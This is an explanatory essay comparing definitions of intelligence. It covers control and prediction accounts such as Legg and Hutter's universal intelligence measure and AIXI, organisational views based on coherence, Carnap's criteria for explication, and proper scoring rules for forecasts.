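# What Intelligence Is: Control and Prediction, or Coherence and the Integration of Difference

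## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence usually means the abilities that people use to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Most accounts also attribute it to animals and some machines. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied it for more than a century without agreeing on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI).

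Many writers define intelligence by its results. For them, a system is intelligent to the extent that it predicts what will happen or steers events towards its goals. Others define it by how a mind is organised, either how well its parts fit together or how much difference it can integrate. Definitions based on adaptation fall somewhere between these two kinds.

The choice of definition matters because the same system can rank high by one and low by another. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish beats every human player, whatever moves they make, and Soares and Yudkowsky count this as intelligence in a narrow domain. By a definition that requires a unified understanding of the world, Stockfish would rank very low, because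 it has no knowledge of anything beyond the board.

### Four test cases

The chess engine is the first of four cases that anyone proposing a definition should be able to classify. Soares and Yudkowsky defend their definition by comparing the word "intelligence" with the word "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but people group them together because they all turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, they write, "an intelligent device is anything that does intelligence's work."

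The next case is a lookup table, a stored list of questions and their answers. Vieira (2025), in *Toward Coherence Driven Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such a table makes no errors on the data it was built from and is still "incapable of thought". In this essay, which reports no experiments, he uses the table to argue against the idea that intelligence comes from reducing error. The example is weaker than it looks because the table has no answers to questions outside its list, so someone who judges intelligence only by results can also deny that the table is intelligent. Separating the two views would require a table so large that nobody ever asks a question outside its list.

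*Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (Frosini, 2008), which proves a theorem linking the two, measures a thing's intelligence by its survival, counted as the number of consecutive time steps through which an observer keeps finding it in its world. This seems to make a sequoia more intelligent than a man, since it outlives him by many centuries. Frosini, a mathematician at the University of Bologna, calls this objection "easy but misleading" because the measure applies only inside a suitably chosen model. A chess player, for example, would be judged in a world of chess games, where the threats are the opponent's moves, rather than by her metabolism and immune system. For the man and the tree, Frosini suggests a world in which they compete directly, where the man could easily destroy the tree.

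Frosini replies that the dangers in the model should be what a human being considers problems to be solved. This saves the definition, but whoever builds the model must then already have a view about which problems call for intelligence. The choice of model therefore depends on the everyday notion of intelligence that the formula was supposed to replace.

The last case adapts a story by Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, which Psych Safety (2025) quotes. In a small room of the Harvard library, someone wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where no one was sitting. Follett called this integration rather than compromise, because neither gave anything up. She had only wanted to keep the north wind off her, and the other reader had only wanted more air. They settled the matter without help, but professional mediators have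 adopted the story. Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett*, a post on a mediation blog, criticizes the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* for crediting her with little else. The test case adds a mediator, who hears two incompatible demands and finds an arrangement that meets both sides' needs. One can praise the mediator for the outcome, or for seeing that each side's demand differed from its need. It is also less clear than in chess whose goal the mediator has reached.

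### Carnap's criteria

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of logic and science, faced a similar dispute over the word "probability". In 1950 he described the task of replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one fit for science, which he called explication. He called the everyday concept the explicandum and its exact replacement the explicatum, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

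An explication replaces an inexact concept, so no fact settles whether the replacement matches the original, and the explication cannot be true or false in the ordinary way. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows Carnap in holding that it "makes no good sense" to ask whether a solution is right or wrong, and that the useful question is whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. The computer scientist Pei Wang had already applied this method to AI in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions, two kinds that people often confuse. A dictionary definition reports how speakers use a word, so a survey of speakers could show it to be mistaken. A working definition proposes a use that researchers adopt as a goal, and it can serve that purpose well or badly.

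Carnap gave four criteria for judging such proposals: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Both Wang and Chen apply all four to intelligence.

Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Chen's example of failure is a definition of intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what people meant by the word. Wang argues that a definition should be able to apply to an average human being, since otherwise it would be about something else. It should not rule out every non-human mind in advance, because that would make "intelligence" a synonym for "human intelligence". Nor should it cover everything, since most people do not think of a program that sorts a list as intelligent.

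The four test cases mostly check similarity to ordinary use, so one odd result does not rule out a definition. Carnap allowed "considerable differences" from ordinary use where they benefit science. His example is the word "fish", which in its older sense included whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes these mammals, which he called Piscis. A definition that ranked a chess engine above a thoughtful child would need a comparable scientific benefit to justify that ranking.

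Exactness concerns the rules for using the concept. The Cambridge Dictionary defines intelligence partly as the ability "to understand and learn well", and Chen objects that "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence" itself. He also requires the words in a definition to mean the same thing for people and machines. "Memory" fails because one can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Wang likewise warns against relying on "mind", "thinking" or "wisdom" without defining them first. He also notes that a formal definition still needs interpretation when someone applies it. Frosini's sequoia illustrates this difficulty. Although the lifetime is an exact number, someone must judge which world to measure it in.

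For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if it helps people state many general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes fruitfulness as a matter of degree, in that the new concept should be more fruitful than the old one. Because AI researchers are trying to build intelligence, Wang also wants the definition to guide design by marking which features of the human mind a machine must reproduce and which it can leave out. Chen looks for testability, and admits that only later science can show whether a concept was fruitful.

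Simplicity comes last. Carnap wanted the concept to be only as simple as the other three requirements permit.

The criteria conflict with one another. In his online notes *Working Definition*, Wang observes that a more exact and simpler definition is often further from the word's original meaning, while a theory that keeps to everyday usage becomes too uncertain to be fruitful. In the 2019 paper he compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights. Two people could therefore agree on how well a definition meets each criterion and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Carnap's method can rule out a definition based on the 100-metre run, but it is less likely to decide between definitions that each do well on a different criterion.

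Carnap also asked whether the parties to a dispute were trying to explicate the same thing. In the dispute over probability, he concluded that they were not. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, others meant how often something happens in the long run, and he thought no wider concept covered both. The word "intelligence" may hide a similar split between what a mind achieves and how coherent it is. Chen wants a single concept, so that "she is more intelligent than he" and "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" mean the same kind of thing. Wang accepts more division and regards the main ways of defining AI as different research fields that share a name for historical reasons. Soares and Yudkowsky are relaxed about the label ("Words are just words") and ask only that readers use their meaning when judging their claims. Using separate names for achievement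 and coherence would end some of the argument, but it would not settle the factual question of whether a system can have one without the other.

### Results, process and organisation

Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by three sequences: what it perceives (P), the internal states it passes through (S) and what it does (A). He then sorts definitions of AI by the respect in which a machine has to resemble a person:

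- Structure: perceptions, internal states and actions all match, as in a simulation of the brain.
- Behaviour: perceptions and actions match, whatever happens inside. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, belongs here.
- Capability: the machine produces the same solutions to given problems.
- Function: it carries out the same mental operations, such as planning or learning, each mapping a problem to a solution.
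- Principle: one general rule leads from a lifetime of experience to a lifetime of behaviour, in the machine as in the person.

The type of definition someone picks can change their answer to whether machines could become far more intelligent than people. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang sees no limit to how far machines may exceed people. If it is a set of principles, he thinks a machine that follows them may solve some problems better than people do, but could not be a "superintelligence" of a wholly different order.

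A coarser sorting, by whether a definition refers to results or to process, fits this dispute better. Definitions by results refer to success at control or prediction. Control, or steering, means bringing about chosen outcomes across varying circumstances. Prediction means assigning probabilities to what a system will observe and scoring them against what it then observes. Definitions by process refer to change in the system itself. The main example is adaptation, in which a system changes its own behaviour or organisation to cope with conditions it has not met before. Wang's own definition is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

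Definitions by organisation define intelligence by how a system is arranged internally. Some are based on coherence, the degree to which a system's beliefs or representations support one another and do not conflict. Others are based on the integration of difference, in which distinct elements or views form a working whole without losing what distinguishes them, or on the capacity to work with a contradiction, two things that cannot both be true or both be done.

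The categories overlap. Frosini thinks of intelligence as adaptation but measures it by survival, which is a result. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts much of his account but suggests that task success should play "a slightly larger role". In a definition collected by Legg and Hutter, the psychologist Jean Piaget describes a mind that fits new experience into its existing schemata and constantly alters the schemata to make it fit, which is both organisation and process.

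These definitions of intelligence concern what a system can do or how its workings fit together, not whether it is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all. Wang would keep consciousness out of the definition because it is at least as vague as intelligence, and Soares and Yudkowsky ask readers not to take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial consciousness".

Published surveys focus heavily on results and process. Chen examines six candidates: IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. He proposes an extended version of the last. None of the six is based on coherence or integration. Legg and Hutter find three features shared by the seventy or so definitions they collect: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on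 adapting to different goals and environments. They use these features to build their own definition, which is about reaching goals.

Only a few entries in their collection are about organisation. The psychologist Joseph Peterson called intelligence a biological mechanism that brings a complexity of stimuli together and gives them "a somewhat unified effect in behavior". R. W. Young called it the faculty of perceiving order in a situation that had seemed disordered. Both definitions are among the psychologists' entries, and none of the 18 entries from AI researchers defines intelligence by how well the parts of a mind fit together.

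The organisational view has fewer formal statements than its rivals, and its supporters are spread across philosophy, psychology and essays, with no common measure. Vieira's case for coherence is a blog essay. In their introduction to *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of a philosophy journal, Hooke, McGrath and colleagues (2023) argue that human intelligence includes "an intention toward truth" and is more than following rules. *Systems Explaining Systems* (Semmler, 2026), a preprint by a master's student in Munich, traces intelligence to forming, refining and integrating causal connections. Definitions like these are absent from Chen's list; he did not consider and reject them. In any case, a count of published definitions is evidence only of how people use the word.

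The organisational view does lose some exactness because it lacks formal statements. Vieira asks for models that are "meaningful" and "exhibit explanatory adequacy", but a tester would need much fuller definitions to apply either phrase. Definitions by results have a weakness on similarity. Wang observes that people usually do not call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility in turn, even when the method works perfectly. They evidently consider how the answer was reached as well as whether it is correct.

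## Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

When intelligence is defined as control, an agent's intelligence depends only on what it can bring about, not on how it arrived at its answer. Legg and Hutter (2007) give such a definition in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Much of the case for this view is that observers can check whether an agent reaches its goals. An agent that never acted on any goal might still be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could tell, and its intelligence would make no practical difference. Success at goals also provides a common scale for comparing a dog, a person and a program.

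Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence needs no separate requirement for real understanding, because a broad enough measure of performance already counts any understanding that helps an agent do better in some well-defined situation. If understanding never helps, they do not see how anyone could define it. The same argument applies to coherence, which on this view matters only as a means of control. A defender of coherence could probably best reply that a definition should name the cause of good performance, much as chemists define gold by its atomic number and not by its colour.

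### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence into a formula using the framework of reinforcement learning. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The reward indicates how well the agent is doing, as a treat does for an animal that cannot follow instructions. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

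The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is then:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything that has happened so far. The formula places no limits on how the agent works inside.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The set E contains every such rule that a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
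- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

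There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

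The score also depends on expected reward, which separates intelligence from luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for "Yes" and nothing for "No", so a sensible player soon says "Yes" every time. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in round 13. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern may survive, but Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the intelligent answer.

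A case with only two environments shows how the weights work. One has a complexity of 3 bits and the other 10 bits.

| | Reward in the 3-bit environment (weight 1/8) | Reward in the 10-bit environment (weight 1/1024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1126 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1010 |

Agent A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/1024, and B scores 0.8/8 + 1.0/1024. A's total is higher because the simple environment counts 128 times as much as the complex one, which makes A's small lead there outweigh B's large lead in the complex environment. With this weighting, B would score higher only if the second environment had a complexity of 6 bits or fewer. If both environments counted equally, B would average 0.9 and A would average 0.5.

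Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter compare this with the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Mathematicians can only test for some regularities, but if a fixed list of tests defined randomness, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. The agent with the highest possible Υ, which Hutter named AIXI, also cannot be computed. It considers every environment that fits its experience, weights them by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

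*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. It uses the score, in a way it describes as "not literal", to support the idea of a continuum of intelligence from human level up to AIXI. It also points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training method together, not with a trained model.

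### The weight on simple environments

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and think people interpret it in very different ways. They also see no reason to settle on one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, since a scientist could report what each predicts. Above all, they know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones.

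The first two complaints apply better to the razor in general than to this formula. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a programming language, and the sum includes every environment instead of picking one. The third complaint is harder to answer. Genewein and colleagues defend the weights as "not an arbitrary choice" but one that follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Part of this is easy to confirm, since only finitely many environments fall below any given level of complexity, and so weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. But they need not halve with each bit, and a finite sum doesn't determine how to weight a 3-bit environment against a 10-bit one.

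One could try to do without weights. Dominitz and Manski start from decision theory, where the first step is to discard any dominated action. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. They say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions, only "reasonable" ways. Neither agent in the table dominates the other, so this method would leave them unranked.

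In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the same holds for all agents once every computable environment is included. For any policy, or way of behaving, one can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival, so no policy dominates any other. Giving every environment equal weight would not produce a ranking either, because under the "No Free Lunch" theorems, roughly, all methods do equally well on average when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter answer critics who cite these theorems by pointing out that Υ weights environments unequally. Every ranking by Υ therefore depends on the weights, as it did for agents A and B.

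### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Formally, K is defined relative to a reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This hardly matters for large objects, but it can reverse a ranking. If the first environment in the table took 10 bits on another machine and the second took 3, agent B would score 0.1258 and agent A only 0.0134.

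Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They imagined an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, and they chose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. With that machine, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to 0, while every agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1.

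The weights can also make almost any behaviour look intelligent. Suppose most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no reward from then on if the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence that it could safely depart, because the environment looks normal the whole time. With weights like these, no policy does noticeably better than the protected one, even if the protected policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

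One can object that such machines are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The rigged machines are also not very far from ordinary ones. If the threat only has to hold while the protected policy expects a reward above 0.001, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) claims that any class of machines well suited to learning from data must exclude arbitrary weightings, which narrows the choice but does not identify a particular machine.

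Prediction suffers less from this problem than control does. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that its guarantee about average prediction error keeps the same form when the machine changes, although the constants can grow exponentially with the length of the translation program. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it guessed, so it learns from its mistakes, whereas an agent that avoids an action never learns what that action would have led to.

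Making the agent explore more can therefore help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. But Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. And although exploration can improve the agent, its score still depends on the machine used to calculate it.

Genewein and colleagues now concede that the choice of machine may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. They suggest training systems on as much data from interesting sources as possible, so that the preferences come from the data rather than the machine. They also mention limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. This would make the score more relevant to people, but someone would have to decide which tasks qualify.

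### Steering as work

Soares and Yudkowsky's account of intelligence in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no formula, so it avoids the problem of the reference machine. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction, as the stock market does with share prices, and steering, as Stockfish does in chess. They judge a system by the work it does, as one would an engine, so their definition doesn't require particular parts, such as a learning module or a deliberation module.

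An observer can score predictions against what happens, but to judge how well someone steers, the observer must know where they are trying to go. People can steer toward different goals, and two generals on opposite sides can be equally skilled. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, ordering a pineapple pizza is a mistake for Alice and a success for Bob.

Legg and Hutter avoid the question of what an agent's goal is by having the environment supply the reward, so their measure is wrong about an agent that wants something else. A grandmother who skilfully loses at chess so that her grandson can win has steered the game to the result she wanted, but she would get nothing from a reward for winning. Soares and Yudkowsky can count her as a good player, but they have to work out her goal from what she does. An observer with enough freedom to invent goals could credit anything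 with success, even a stone, by saying that its goal is to lie still.

The words "across varying circumstances" in the definition of control limit that freedom. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, but a matchstick in its path can stop it. A mouse heading for the same spot will go around the matchstick. The more kinds of obstacles a system gets past to reach the same outcome, the better the evidence that it is steering toward it.

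### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Soares and Yudkowsky support the division between prediction and steering with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Four axioms describe the agent's preferences:

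- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

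An agent satisfies all four if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

The utility numbers come from continuity. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. We can give tea a utility of 1 and water 0. If she is indifferent between getting coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, coffee has a utility of 0.7. Independence then allows her to swap coffee for that lottery wherever coffee appears. Any lottery over the three drinks therefore reduces to some chance of tea, with water otherwise, and transitivity ensures that she prefers the higher chance of tea.

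Soares and Yudkowsky's rough version of the result is that anything which pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. This goes beyond the theorem in two ways. First, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together from a longer list of axioms. Second, the claim about inefficiency needs a separate argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up where they started with less money. This is a good reason to obey transitivity but a weaker reason to obey completeness, because a person with no settled preference between two careers can refuse to trade.

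The theorem assumes that an agent satisfies the axioms, but people often violate them. Many prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953, and no assignment of utilities fits both choices.

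The theorem also does not imply that an agent who satisfies the axioms has a utility function stored in its head, since the numbers describe its choices and need not cause them. Satisfying the axioms does not require ability either, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every axiom and may never do anything.

Soares and Yudkowsky themselves conclude, more modestly, that a mind that performs a difficult task very well must be doing both belief-like and preference-like work, perhaps unconsciously. They illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If he later refuses to buy them cheaply, his failure to reach them has distorted his belief about their taste, and he loses something he wanted.

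### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, showed that control requires at least one thing inside an agent. According to his law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

Suppose wind pushes a boat 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees off course, and a helmsman can steer back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. The table shows the remaining error.

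| Push from the wind | Steer back 0° | Steer back 1° | Steer back 2° | Steer back 3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1° | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2° | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3° | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With all four responses, the helmsman can always bring the error to zero. If the rudder allows only 0° and 2°, the best he can do is keep the error to 0 or 1. If the rudder is stuck, all four errors remain possible. No column contains the same number twice, so with any one response, different winds leave different errors. The number of different outcomes therefore cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With four disturbances and two responses, at least two outcomes remain, or one bit of uncertainty.

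The law does not apply in this form when a single response can absorb several disturbances, as a heavy keel might. Having enough responses also does not guarantee success, because a helmsman who chose among the four at random would do badly. He has to match each response to the wind, so something in him must change when the wind changes.

A system that controls a lot therefore needs much internal difference. This supports the organisational view only in part, because Ashby's law doesn't require those differences to form a whole. The helmsman could work from a card with four separate instructions. Ashby and Roger Conant later made a stronger claim in their good regulator theorem, that a regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

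### Thermostats, chess engines and lookup tables

A thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature through changing weather, so it meets the definition of control. Critics take this as proof that the definition is too loose. Defenders usually reply that intelligence comes in degrees and depends on breadth. A heating thermostat has little breadth, because it can only turn the heat on or off and can't cool a room on a hot day.

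Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Its universal intelligence is very low because it does very well in only one environment, which has little weight in the measure, and poorly nearly everywhere else. They rank it below a simple learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

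This reply works for natural choices of reference machine, but Leike and Hutter's result covers any policy that a computer can carry out, including Deep Blue's. Deep Blue therefore scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine. To rule that out, defenders of the formula need an independent reason for treating chess as a small part of the world. Most people would accept such a reason without argument because they can see how much else there is to do, but it comes from their knowledge of the world and not from the mathematics.

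Requiring success across many environments does not exclude lookup tables. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by following a stored table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period, because later rewards count for very little. Legg and Hutter do not care whether an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They also do not count efficiency as part of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent merely because its brain was smaller.

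Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. This makes it harder than it looks for their definition to meet Wang's requirement that a definition should apply to an average human being. Limiting the environments to tasks that matter to people would raise the human score, but the formula would lose much of the independence from human interests that made it universal.

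## Intelligence as the ability to predict

An observer can judge prediction, unlike steering, without knowing what the predictor wants. This is much of the appeal of defining intelligence as entirely or mostly prediction.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast is easy when someone says "it will rain" and it rains, but most useful forecasts are uncertain. Someone who thinks the sky is probably blue, possibly grey and certainly not black should get the most credit if it is blue and some credit if it is grey.

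The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why the obvious way of giving that credit fails. Suppose a forecaster puts a number on each possibility, and her score is the number she put on the one that occurs. She will do best by putting an enormous number on everything. If the numbers must add up to 100%, she will do best by putting all of it on the most likely outcome. For an event with an 80% chance, claiming certainty scores 1 point 80% of the time, or 0.8 on average. Honestly reporting 80% for the event and 20% against it scores less, averaging 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term but doesn't change the conclusion.)

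Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can expect to do best by reporting the probability she actually believes. One proper score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. The table compares the logarithmic score with the linear score when the true chance is 80%.

| Reported probability | Average linear score | Average logarithmic score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
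| 50% | 0.50 | −1.000 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.759 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.722 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.786 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

The best possible logarithmic score is 0. Someone who claims certainty and is wrong even once can never recover.

Other scores are also proper, such as the quadratic or Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Soares and Yudkowsky prefer the logarithm because it alone gives the same total however the questions are divided. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a blue sky and, independently, a 50% chance of dry ground, and both happen. The logarithmic scores for the two questions are −0.322 and −1, which add up to −1.322. If they are combined into a single question with four possible answers, the forecaster gave "blue and dry" a 40% chance, which also scores −1.322. The quadratic penalty is 0.58 for two questions but 0.54 for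 one.

Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that there is roughly only one really good way to evaluate a predictor, and they expect good predictors with the same information to converge because they all predict the same reality. Any competent model of the view from a window will predict a blue, grey or black sky, not a plaid one. Their conclusion about evaluation holds once someone has fixed the questions. If one forecaster is better on share prices and another on the weather, the forecasters' overall ranking depends on how much each subject counts, just as Υ depended on the weights of environments.

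### Prediction as compression

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that the most efficient code uses about −log2 p bits for an event of probability p. A predictor's logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, is therefore also the length of the message needed to record what happened in a code based on its predictions.

Suppose a weather station reports the colour of the sky each day, and its forecaster expects blue half the time, grey a quarter of the time, and white and red an eighth each. The best code is 0 for blue, 10 for grey, 110 for white and 111 for red. If the forecaster is right, a report takes 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits for a code that treats all four colours alike. If the colours are in fact equally common, the same code takes an average of 2.25 bits, so worse forecasts make the file longer.

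The mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave this connection its most general form in the 1960s. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes his method as feeding a universal computer a program made of fair coin flips. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. Coin flips produce any particular program of n bits with probability 2^(−n), so sequences with short programs get the most weight, as simple environments do in Υ. To predict the next symbol, one compares the probabilities of the possible continuations. Like Υ, these probabilities are incomputable, but they show why finding a short description of data and predicting how the data continues are nearly the same task.

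Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, object that adaptive behaviour needs more than compression, because an animal also has to represent the relationships in its data that matter for what it is doing. A defender of compression can answer that any relationship which makes the data more predictable also makes it more compressible. But a bit saved on the pattern of the leaves counts as much as a bit saved on the approach of a tiger, so this answer doesn't explain how the animal would pick out the relationships that matter.

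### Prediction as the core of intelligence

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to neuroscience, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that prediction is the main function of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. If someone moved the handle of your front door by a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, even if you had not been thinking about it. Hawkins took this as a sign that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next.

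Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes a stronger claim in *What is Intelligence?* (2025). He posits that intelligence is equivalent to solving prediction rather than a side effect of it. According to a summary by MIT's Poggio Lab, he finds the same property in everything from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. In 2021 he had spent many nights chatting with LaMDA, a language model that Google had trained to predict the next word. It could pass aptitude tests and hold an interesting, if imperfect, conversation.

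He defends this with functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind or an organ is what it does. An artificial kidney made of carbon nanotubes is a kidney if it does what a kidney does. This example shows at most that the material doesn't matter, and doesn't establish that the function of intelligence is prediction. Soares and Yudkowsky make nearly the same argument using engines, and conclude that the function of intelligence includes steering as well as prediction.

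David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University, holds only that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. He argues for this partly by objecting to measures of intelligence based on goals. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), he imagines two agents who each want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and think of the same plan, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on success would rate the strong agent as more intelligent, although the two differ only in strength. He adds that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, and that clever people often choose goals they fail to reach.

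His alternative measure works in four steps:

1. Record the agent's predictions about its own future internal states, such as its sensor readings. A simple robot, a dog and a person in the same room sense different things, and it would be unfair to mark a person on predicting smells that only the dog can detect.
2. Compare each predicted probability distribution with the actual one, give a match between 0 and 1, and add up the matches over every state of the environment that the agent can tell apart.
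3. Multiply the total by how hard the predictions are to compress, since simple environments are easier to predict.
4. Add the results for different environments, with a discount for similar ones. If two environments are almost identical, the discount is about a half, so mastering the second adds almost nothing.

Gamez tried this on a simulated agent in a set of mazes. To find the true probabilities, his program switched off the agent's learning and made it try every move from every square. When the observer knows the true probabilities, Gamez's formula gives an honest forecaster in the 80% case a perfect match of 1, and gives 0.68 to someone who claims certainty. Outside a small maze, observers can usually only compare forecasts with single outcomes. The honest forecaster would then average 0.59 and the one who claims certainty 0.8, which again favours false certainty.

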